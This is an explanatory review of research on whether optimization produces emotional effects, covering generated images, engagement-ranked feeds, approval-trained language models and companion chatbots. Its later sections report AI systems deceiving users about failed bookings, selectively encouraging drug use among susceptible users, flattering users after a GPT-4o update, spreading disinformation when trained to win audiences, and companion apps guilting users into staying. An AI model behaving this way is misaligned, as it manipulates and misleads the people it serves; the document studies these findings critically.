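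Pictures show a similar pattern. Arango's *Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads* found that AI-generated images made charity advertisements less effective, partly because people felt less empathy and anticipated less guilt. Charities could reduce the damage by stressing an ethical reason for using such images. In extraordinary circumstances, people accepted the images and responded to them much as they did to real ones.

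These results make it harder to say how well generated material moves people. Participants in Gilbert and colleagues' study, for instance, did not know where the pictures came from. Outside the laboratory, people often see labels, hear rumours or have their own suspicions about a picture's origin, so the same pictures may affect them less.

### Awe

Participants read a definition and then rated the library's pictures for awe on a single question. Generated scenes averaged 4.97 and photographs 4.59. The gap of 0.38 is slightly more than the 0.32 at which people begin to call one picture more awe-inspiring than another. When comparing matched pairs, people also chose the generated picture more often than the photograph.

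This is decent evidence that generated scenery can match photographs of scenery. Whether it is better is still unclear because this result, like every other in the table, depends on a handful of pictures. A single question also can't separate awe from admiration. Psychologists often describe awe as a sense of something vast that strains one's understanding, but a viewer who only finds a mountain beautiful may give the same rating as one who feels awe.

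No program in these studies was designed to increase awe. The researchers noticed that Midjourney seemed to produce awe-inspiring scenes more consistently than other generators, but they didn't test this formally. EmoGen had awe as one of its targets, but it learned from emotion labels on pictures. The searches that learned from people's live ratings targeted fear and pleasantness. Adapting one of them to awe would require little more than asking participants a different question.

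Still pictures may be a poor medium for provoking emotions such as sadness and awe. A picture shown on a laptop for four seconds lacks the size of a cathedral or the duration of a symphony, so ratings of such pictures are weak evidence of what generated music, film or virtual reality could evoke.

### Why some emotions may be easier

The measurements support only a partial explanation. Excitement was among the weakest emotions for both photographs and generated pictures, so the difficulty there probably lies with still pictures or with the emotion itself. But photographs evoked anger fairly strongly, and generated pictures evoked it less.

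The library's makers blame safety filters for much of this weakness. Early on, the image generators refused to depict street fights or cruelty to animals, the kinds of scenes that make people angry. Later models were less strict, and in the final study, disgust pictures of adults averaged 5.72, compared with 5.39 for the photographs in the first study. This fits the explanation, but the two studies used different people and pictures. A direct test would have one generator make the same scenes with its filters on and off.

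Another possibility is that some emotions need a story, not just an object. Rotten food is disgusting no matter who left it there, but anger usually requires someone to blame, and a picture of a wrecked car doesn't show whether the driver was drunk or unlucky. Without that information, a viewer may feel sad or afraid instead. This is conjecture, but it would be easy to test by showing people the same picture with and without a caption that names a culprit.

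Personal history may matter too, since a stranger's child can look sweet without making anyone feel love. Maciej Behnke, the library's lead researcher, hopes to tailor pictures to individuals because the things that cause joy, fear or anger vary widely from person to person (Dolan, 2026, *AI can generate images that are just as effective*). The custom-written stories suggest that this could work better than adapting pictures to a whole culture, but the system would need to know a good deal about each person.

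## Does optimizing for engagement produce outrage?

In most of the systems discussed so far, somebody chose which emotion to provoke. Social media feeds are instead ranked for engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, replies and shares, and any anger they cause is a side effect. On Twitter, this side effect was real but fairly small. Engagement ranking selected angrier tweets, and readers said those tweets made them somewhat angrier. We have much less evidence about text that a model writes to win engagement, because the people who train such models have rarely asked readers how they feel.

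### How a feed ranks posts

A user's friends and followed accounts produce more posts than anyone will read, so the platform has to choose an order. Ranking by engagement takes four steps:

1. **Predict.** For each post, a model estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on.
2. **Weight.** The system multiplies each probability by a number that the company has set for that reaction.
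3. **Sum.** It adds up the results to get the post's score.
4. **Sort.** The highest scores go to the top of the feed.

If $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, the score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k p_k.$$

In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

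The weight given to each type of reaction can matter as much as the predicted number of reactions. Suppose a feed has three posts to rank. The table gives invented predictions for every 100 people who see each post, and the post's total points if a like is worth one point and each other reaction is worth either one or five.

| Post | Likes | "Love" | "Angry" | Score, weight 1 | Score, weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
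| Holiday photo | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wedding photo | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 21 |
| Library closure | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

With equal weights, the library closure ranks last. It overtakes the holiday photo once an angry reaction counts for more than two likes, although only 2 in 100 readers click the angry button. The wedding photo gains even more, because the heavier weight applies to every strong reaction.

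### Facebook's five-point reactions

In 2016 Facebook added five reactions, "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry", to the like button. From 2017 its ranking system counted each of them as five likes, according to internal documents reported in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). Facebook reasoned that posts with many reactions kept people on the site. Some employees saw the problem early, and one warned of a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

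Facebook gave all the new reactions the same weight, although the Post's headline suggests that it singled out anger for a reward. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* raised this objection. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Posts therefore received 125 to 150 points from "love" for every 5 from "angry".

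That correction is fair, but the weights could still have added anger to the feed. "Love" reactions probably go to posts about babies and weddings that would have ranked well on likes anyway, whereas a post that annoys people may get few likes and depend on angry reactions for its rank. Measuring how much anger the weights added would require comparing feeds with and without them.

Facebook later cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog summary of the Post's reporting, reports that the cut had no effect on engagement. If so, Facebook did not need to weight angry reactions to keep people on the site.

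### Replies on X

Researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024 and asked the users about their values. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, but posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) explains the likely reason. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but often replied to things they didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm seemed to learn more from them than from likes.

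The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Co-author Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that this could be because X has more right-wing posts, or because Democrats are more willing to argue with posts they dislike.

The study was observational, and a post that conflicts with someone's values doesn't necessarily make them angry. But in August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely confirmed the mechanism, writing that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a response). X had just multiplied the predictor's weight by 15 for posts by friends, which Bier said reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. If that figure is right, much of the outrage came from one weight rather than from engagement ranking in general.

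### What Twitter's ranking chose

Milli and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether engagement ranking favors anger. In February 2023, they had 806 Twitter users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and reported what emotions the author was expressing and what they felt themselves.

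The table gives the difference between the ranked tweets and the recent ones, in standard deviations, so the figures work much like Cohen's d.

| Emotion | Expressed by the author | Felt by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Anxiety | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Sadness | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Anger, political tweets only | 0.75 | 0.37 |

Anger rose the most, but readers' own anger rose only about half as much as the anger they saw in the tweets. The effect on readers is small by the usual rule of thumb. They also felt slightly happier (0.12), so the algorithm favored tweets that evoked several emotions, anger most of all. This surprised Milli and colleagues, who had predicted that ranked tweets would leave people happier and less angry, on the theory that companies keep whichever algorithm brings users back.

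The figures for expressed anger may be too high, because readers tend to overestimate outrage. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked people who had written political messages how outraged they had been, and found that observers consistently guessed too high, especially those who spent a lot of time learning about politics on social media. Milli and colleagues got similar results when they had OpenAI's GPT-4 label the tweets, but those labels also reflect only how a tweet reads.

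A newer experiment suggests that the problem also occurs outside Twitter. Northwestern University (2026) describes a study on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, over the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. Engagement-based algorithms increased the moral outrage and political content in people's feeds. A redesign that diversified the feed reduced this amplification without making the platform less enjoyable.

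### Is it what users want?

One reply is that users cause this themselves, because someone who follows angry commentators will see angry posts however the feed is ranked. Milli and colleagues cite YouTube studies that give this some support, finding that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than through recommendations.

On Twitter, people's choice of whom to follow can't explain the whole difference, because the comparison tweets came from the accounts each person followed. Over months, the algorithm's effect is harder to separate from that choice, because people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has already shown them.

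To test whether people wanted the angry tweets, Milli and colleagues also asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see more like it. People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor measure of which political tweets people said they wanted.

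The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about 20, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and made people less angry than the engagement feed did. It was also more one-sided. The drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So users' preferences explain part of what they see. People seem to dislike being attacked more than they dislike hostility in general. The researchers couldn't tell whether people would have welcomed civil posts by opponents, because each feed drew on only about 20 tweets.

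Other research finds a gap between what people click and what they would choose. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds around values they had picked, and the resulting order of posts did not correlate with the engagement-based order. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from those an ideal feed would put first. Stated preferences have their own bias, since people may describe a more high-minded feed than they would read.

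### Does a different feed change how people feel?

Milli and colleagues asked people about one tweet at a time. Two experiments changed the feed itself.

The earlier study, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), is Facebook's notorious experiment on emotional contagion, the spread of feelings from one person to another. For a week in January 2012, the researchers hid some of the positive posts from some users' feeds and some of the negative posts from others'. Software then counted the positive and negative words written by the 689,003 people in the experiment.

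People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, by about one word in a thousand. The largest effect in the study was d = 0.02, so a random user from the altered group would score further in the expected direction than a random user from the comparison group only about 50.6% of the time. The study had enough people to detect this effect, but that doesn't show that it mattered to any of them. The word counts also measure the emotion people expressed, which may differ from what they felt. Someone whose friends have stopped posting cheerful news may write less cheerfully out of tact.

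The study found only a small effect but drew a strong public reaction. The journal, PNAS, later published an expression of concern because readers had questioned whether the users had given informed consent or had any chance to opt out.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) obtained consent, targeted a narrower kind of post and asked people what they felt. Their 1,256 participants used X for ten days in the summer of 2024 with a browser extension that could reorder the feed. A language model scored political posts on eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers targeted posts with at least four of them.

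After three days with unchanged feeds, one group had hostile posts pushed far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91% relative to its control group. Another group had an average of about 11 extra ones inserted each day, which raised exposure by 23%. People rated their feelings from 0 to 100 in short surveys that appeared in the feed, often close to where a hostile post was or would have been.

| Feeling | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
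|---|---|---|
| Angry | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sad | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Calm, excited | no significant change | no significant change |
| Warmth toward the other party (surveyed after the study) | +2.1 | −2.5 |

Most participants (74%) reported that the extension had not affected their experience, so they probably did not produce the effect by guessing the hypothesis. The effect was modest, and the groups no longer differed significantly when the researchers surveyed them after the study about their emotions on social media over the past week. Hostile posts therefore seem to cause only short bursts of anger.

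The experiment doesn't show that engagement ranking favors hostile posts, because Piccardi and colleagues chose the posts for their hostility. In an exploratory analysis, these posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, though political posts in general got more than non-political ones.

Reordering the feed also didn't significantly change how much people liked, reposted or visited. Piccardi and colleagues take this as a sign that a platform could demote hostile posts without losing much engagement. They may well be right, but the study could have missed an effect that a company would care about. In the group with extra hostile posts, the repost rate was 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in its control group, and even this apparent doubling wasn't statistically significant.

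### The 2020 election experiments

The main evidence against a lasting effect comes from Facebook and Instagram. Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to replace some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. Milli and colleagues report that the researchers found no significant effect on feelings toward the other party between two weeks and three months after the change. Piccardi and colleagues note that showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources did not measurably change polarization either.

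These results conflict less with the Twitter studies than they seem to, because they concern general attitudes months later, whereas the audit measured feelings about a tweet right after someone read it. A chronological feed also changes which posts of every kind people see, so it is an imprecise way to remove hostile ones. Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts directly and still moved attitudes by only 2 or 3 points out of 100.

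All of these experiments share a limitation, because they change the feed for a few people while everyone else goes on posting as before. If ranking leads politicians and newspapers to write angrier posts, those posts will also appear in chronological feeds, so comparing the two feeds won't measure that part of the effect.

### How likes teach people to be outraged

Some evidence suggests that authors adapt to the engagement they get. In a 2021 study of 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users, William Brady and colleagues at Yale found that people who got more likes and shares than usual for an outraged tweet were more likely to express outrage later. The researchers then controlled the feedback in a simulated version of Twitter, and people rewarded for outrage again learned to express more of it.

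In effect, this is an optimization loop with a person as the generator. An author tries different tones, the audience's response serves as the score, and the tones that score well become more common. The loop can run without a ranking algorithm, although one that shows outraged posts to more people will also raise their scores.

People in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage overall but responded less to feedback, according to the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*. Feedback also had a weaker effect on people who had tweeted for longer. Popular Science's *Social media really is making us more morally outraged* notes that mostly political moderates became more outraged over time. Perhaps people in extreme networks were already as outraged as their audience wanted.

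People can learn to express outrage without learning to feel it. Someone may write "this is disgusting" because the phrase gets likes, and readers will probably take it at face value, since they readily overestimate how outraged others are.

### Does anger always win?

The argument assumes that anger attracts engagement, and the evidence for that is mixed. In five experiments with 2,498 people, Brady and Van Bavel (2025) found that moral and emotional wording made partisans more willing to share political messages. Headlines show a similar but weaker pattern. Dolan (2024) reports in *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption* that on Upworthy, a site famous for clickbait, each extra negative word raised a headline's click rate by an average of 2.3% in relative terms, or from 1,000 clicks to about 1,023. The negative words included sad and frightening ones, so the result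 isn't specific to anger.

What earns engagement varies by platform. *The Language of Approval* (2025) analysed 11 million posts in 100 Reddit communities and estimated that toxicity reduces the likes and awards a post receives. This may be partly because Reddit users can vote posts down and its communities have moderators.

Whether optimization favors outrage also depends on the form of engagement. In *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* (2025), petitions that expressed more outrage spread further. But among petitions that had spread equally far, those that expressed more outrage got fewer signatures. Optimizing for signatures per reader instead of shares would therefore have favored petitions with less outrage.

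### Training a model to win an audience

A generator that learns from engagement can write new angry posts, whereas a feed can only promote existing ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated audiences to study what such training does to language models.

The researchers trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. For each item, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated readers, which were copies of GPT-4o mini given different biographies, commented on both and picked the one they preferred. One training method taught the model to imitate the preferred version. Another, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the readers' comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

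GPT-4o then checked the texts for several kinds of harm. The table shows the results for text feedback. Each win rate compares the trained model with the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Social media: win rate | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
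| Elections: win rate | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Statements with disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Sales: win rate | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |

El and Zou's headline result is a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. It comes from Qwen on the social media task, where the increase amounted to about 3 more posts in every 100. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. Some of the failures were quite minor. For example, one trained model reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78.

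El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, income and education level, but without a biography. The models still learned to win, but the harms changed. Populist rhetoric rose by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by 18%, while election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Whether competition makes models less honest therefore depends a good deal on which readers are judging.

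Populism is the most consistent result and the measure closest to outrage. In one example, Llama or Qwen called a candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution" before training and wrote of the "radical progressive left's assault" on the Constitution afterward. The later wording includes an enemy, which anger usually requires. But El and Zou did not measure anger in the text or in readers.

In their only test of real readers' preferences, people said which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). That is very close to the simulated result, so simulated readers can be a decent guide to real ones for electronics. It is unknown whether this holds for political posts, and real readers may also recognize false claims that simulated ones would miss.

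### Training a model on clicks

Meta trained AdLlama, a new model for its advertising system, on the behaviour of real people. The system suggests new versions of text that an advertiser has written. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the training.

Advertisers had often run the same ad with several texts while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. This gave the researchers pairs of texts in which one had a higher click rate. They trained a reward model $r$ on the pairs, so that the chance of text $a$ beating text $b$ is

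$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}.$$

A one-point advantage means a predicted 73% chance of winning. Predicting click rates directly worked less well because it was worse at ordering similar texts.

They then used reinforcement learning, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. They also had to subtract points for length because the model tended to write overly long ads, a small, harmless example of optimization raising a score in a way nobody wanted.

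For ten weeks in 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%, though the true gain could plausibly be from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers given AdLlama also created more ad versions, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8.

Two extra clicks per 1,000 views is worth a lot of money to Meta, but Jiang and colleagues did not measure what the ads made people feel or whether the ads became more misleading. Clicks were already a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily. Advertisers also had to approve each text before it ran, and they would probably have rejected an ad that sounded furious, so the experiment is a weak test of whether click training leads to outrage. It would be simple to ask people to rate the emotions they feel when reading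 a sample of the old and new ads.

### Does anyone know whether generated outrage works?

People already use generative tools to make ragebait. *AI generation of rage bait* (2025) documents cases of this and links them to online abuse, but case studies can't show whether AI-generated ragebait angers people more than ragebait made without AI.

The closest experiment on text measured engagement with a predictive model instead of human readers. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) trained one comment generator on randomly chosen comments about climate change and another on the most-liked ones. Predicted engagement averaged 2.20 for the first generator's comments and 7.25 for the second's. Extremity made a smaller difference. Comments denying climate change scored 1.91, extreme denial scored 2.37, and comments accepting it scored 3.23. Because these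 scores are all predictions, the generator may be producing comments that the model rates highly but people would not engage with.

*LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) describes a system with one control that makes a headline more engaging and another that pushes it away from clickbait. Together, the controls produced headlines that were more engaging by the paper's measure and stayed closer to the article. Optimizing headlines therefore doesn't have to produce clickbait, provided that someone adds the second control and accepts any loss of clicks.

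Experiments with human readers have not yet tested whether optimizing for engagement produces outrage. *The impact of generative AI on social media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2026) studied AI writing tools with 680 Americans on a realistic platform, but not posts meant to anger anyone. In Caffier and colleagues' study of cancer charities, appeals for help written by GPT-4.5 drew more engagement than those written by humans (d = 0.20). Posts that GPT-4.5 personalized with false details about the reader did worse than its other posts, by d = 0.32 or more.

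Ordinary AI writing may be calmer than the human writing it replaces. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) examined millions of Reddit comments from before and after ChatGPT's release. Liberal commenters moved left and conservative commenters moved right, both by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, while the emotional tone became more moderate. However, a model trained to be polite is a poor guide to how a model trained to maximize shares would write.

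Researchers don't seem to have published any experiment in which they trained a generator on real engagement data and then asked readers how angry its posts made them. They would need to show randomly chosen readers posts that the model wrote about the same news stories before and after training, and ask them to rate anger separately from fear, sadness and disgust. They would also have to check the facts in each post, because making people angry by reporting a real scandal is quite different from doing so by inventing one.

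## Do chatbots learn to keep users through emotion?

Unlike a social media feed, a chatbot can write a reply to a particular user who is about to leave. Several popular companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, often make emotional appeals at that moment, and experiments show that such appeals make people stay longer. Training on user approval can teach a model to flatter or manipulate users, but researchers have not traced the appeals in any companion app to its training.

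### Where could an emotional hook come from?

An emotional hook is a message that uses a feeling, such as guilt or curiosity, to keep someone in a conversation. Suppose a user says goodnight and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The company rewarded the model for long conversations, and replies like this one scored well.
- Someone designed it, for example by instructing the chatbot to play a needy partner.
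- The model picked it up from human writing, in which lovers often object when someone leaves.

These explanations can combine. A model that has learned from romance novels may occasionally produce a clingy reply, and training on engagement could make such replies common. To separate the causes, researchers would need to test the same model before and after engagement training, with and without the company's instructions. Outsiders usually can't do this because they have access only to the finished product.

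### Choosing replies that keep people talking

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published an unusually open account of optimizing for engagement in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took GPT-J, a now long-outdated language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data had led to bland replies.

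For each user message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and a reward model trained on millions of past conversations picked the one to send. One version of the reward model counted a reply as good if the user kept chatting after it. Another counted it as good if the user did not press the button that requests a different reply. A third version required both.

Irvine and colleagues gave each version to a separate group of new users and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the relative change from the same chatbot without a reward model.

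| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't request another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that users rejected barely lengthened conversations, but it raised the number of returning users twice as much as using the replies that prolonged conversations most.

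Rewarding continued chat also means that a polite goodbye usually counts as a failure, because the user doesn't reply, while a plea to stay counts as a success if the user stays to argue. The reward model could therefore have learned to give clingy goodbyes higher scores, but Irvine and colleagues did not analyse which replies scored highly or ask users what they felt. The reward model could also only select from replies that GPT-J had already produced.

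### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, whose thumbs-up or thumbs-down served as the reward.

In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage them. In another set, users asked for help with a booking that failed without their knowledge, and the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

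A model could be expected to learn to encourage drug use when every user rewards it, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage drug use among the susceptible users while giving everyone else ordinary advice. It did so even when the notes did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

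A calculation with invented approval rates shows why training finds this strategy.

| Users | Share of users | Approve of encouragement | Approve of honest advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 2% | 90% | 30% |
| Others | 98% | 10% | 80% |

Honest advice for everyone gets an average approval of 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 79.0%. Encouragement for everyone gets 11.6%. Encouraging the susceptible users and advising the rest honestly gets 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 80.2%. A developer who looked only at the average would see approval rise by about one percentage point and might take it for a small improvement.

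Standard tests did little to reveal the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, the therapy model scored better on such tests but remained harmful.

They also tried having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped falsely confirming failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice. For example, it questioned whether the weather was right for the trip.

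These experiments are good evidence that training on approval can produce selective manipulation, but weak evidence about how often it does. Language models simulated the users, and Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble. They also rewarded approval over one or two exchanges. Training became unstable when they tried up to ten, so the results provide little evidence about a model optimized to keep someone for months.

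### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

Five months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that was trained with a similar reward. The company finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

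The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the sycophancy worse. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

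Tests before the release had looked good. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to launch based on the users' response. It has since promised to add such tests and to let problems of this kind block a release.

The episode is more realistic than the simulations because it involved a real product and real users, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs ratings. It also described a reward for approval rather than time spent, and people may approve of a flattering answer without staying any longer.

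Sycophancy extends beyond that update. The Next Web (2026) reports a Stanford study in *Science* that found 11 leading models were 49% more sycophantic than people. The models affirmed users even when they described harmful or unethical behaviour.

### Does warmth make a model less truthful?

Models can also become sycophantic without any reward for approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) collected chatbot replies from real conversations and rewrote them with more empathy, informal language and validation, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

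The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In some versions of a question, they added a sentence about the user's mood or a wrong answer the user believed. In one example, the user felt down about everything and thought the Earth was flat. A warm model offered sympathy and agreed that the Earth was flat.

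| Version of the question | Extra wrong answers from warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| User admires or defers to the model | 5.2 |
| User is sad | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These increases are substantial, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

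Retraining a model can damage it in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model on one test. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the 7.4-point gap to 7.0 points.

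Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns one habit from human text also learns the other. Their results fit this explanation and are the best evidence here for the influence of human writing. But they did not vary the human text, and some of the warm rewrites may have softened corrections as well as tone. They also only simulated users' sadness, by adding a sentence to a quiz question.

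A company can produce a similar effect deliberately. The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that just instructing two of the models to be warm also increased errors, though by less and less consistently than training did.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The most direct evidence on whether real products use emotion to keep users concerns goodbyes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in some of the longest conversations.

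They then tested six companion apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o simulated a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said they were leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it lowers the figure to 31%. A newer abstract, in Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), gives the headline figure as "over one-third", so the finding has not changed much.

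The manipulative replies differed a lot in severity. The most common kind, about a third of them, suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a friendly host might. Others said that leaving would hurt the chatbot, demanded an answer, or hinted that the user would miss something. In about 13% of the manipulative replies, or 5% of all replies from the five apps, the chatbot acted as if the user could not leave without its permission, sometimes by describing itself grabbing the user.

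### Do the appeals work?

De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 3,458 US adults, although the paper's abstract gives 3,300. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. The chatbot sent a randomly chosen reply, and they could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table gives averages for what they did next.

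| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| Kind goodbye (control) | 0.23 | 16 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Begs the user to stay | 0.93 | 42 |

Every appeal kept people chatting longer than the kind goodbye. The widely quoted figure of up to 14 times more activity comes from the messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply. People who got that reply sent about three more messages and stayed 82 seconds longer, so the multiple is large mainly because people who got a kind goodbye hardly wrote anything.

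The kind goodbye also closed the conversation, while the other replies left it open, so some of the extra activity may have had little to do with emotion. A plain question, such as what time the user planned to be back, would have been a useful additional control. Without one, the experiment shows that these replies delay people but not how much of the delay is due to the emotional appeal.

### Curiosity, anger and good manners

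De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how curious, angry, guilty and eager to continue they had felt just after the reply. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between. If a reply raises curiosity by $a$ points and each extra point goes with $b$ more seconds of chatting, the effect through curiosity is

$$a \times b.$$

The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the "one more thing" reply with the kind goodbye. After a 15-minute chat, the reply raised curiosity from 52.5 to 67.7 on a 100-point scale. Each additional point was associated with about 0.41 extra seconds, so curiosity accounted for about 6 seconds (15.2 × 0.41). If the reply's total effect was close to the 82 seconds in the first experiment, curiosity explains less than a tenth of it.

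Enjoyment was about the same in both groups, at 56.8 and 57.7. This result is more reliable than the estimate for curiosity, because people were randomly assigned a reply but not a level of curiosity. Those who said they were curious may have been more talkative anyway.

In the first experiment, anger was associated with more messages and more words but not more time, probably because annoyed people sent a quick objection. Guilt had no detectable role, which makes sense after only 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot. It might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

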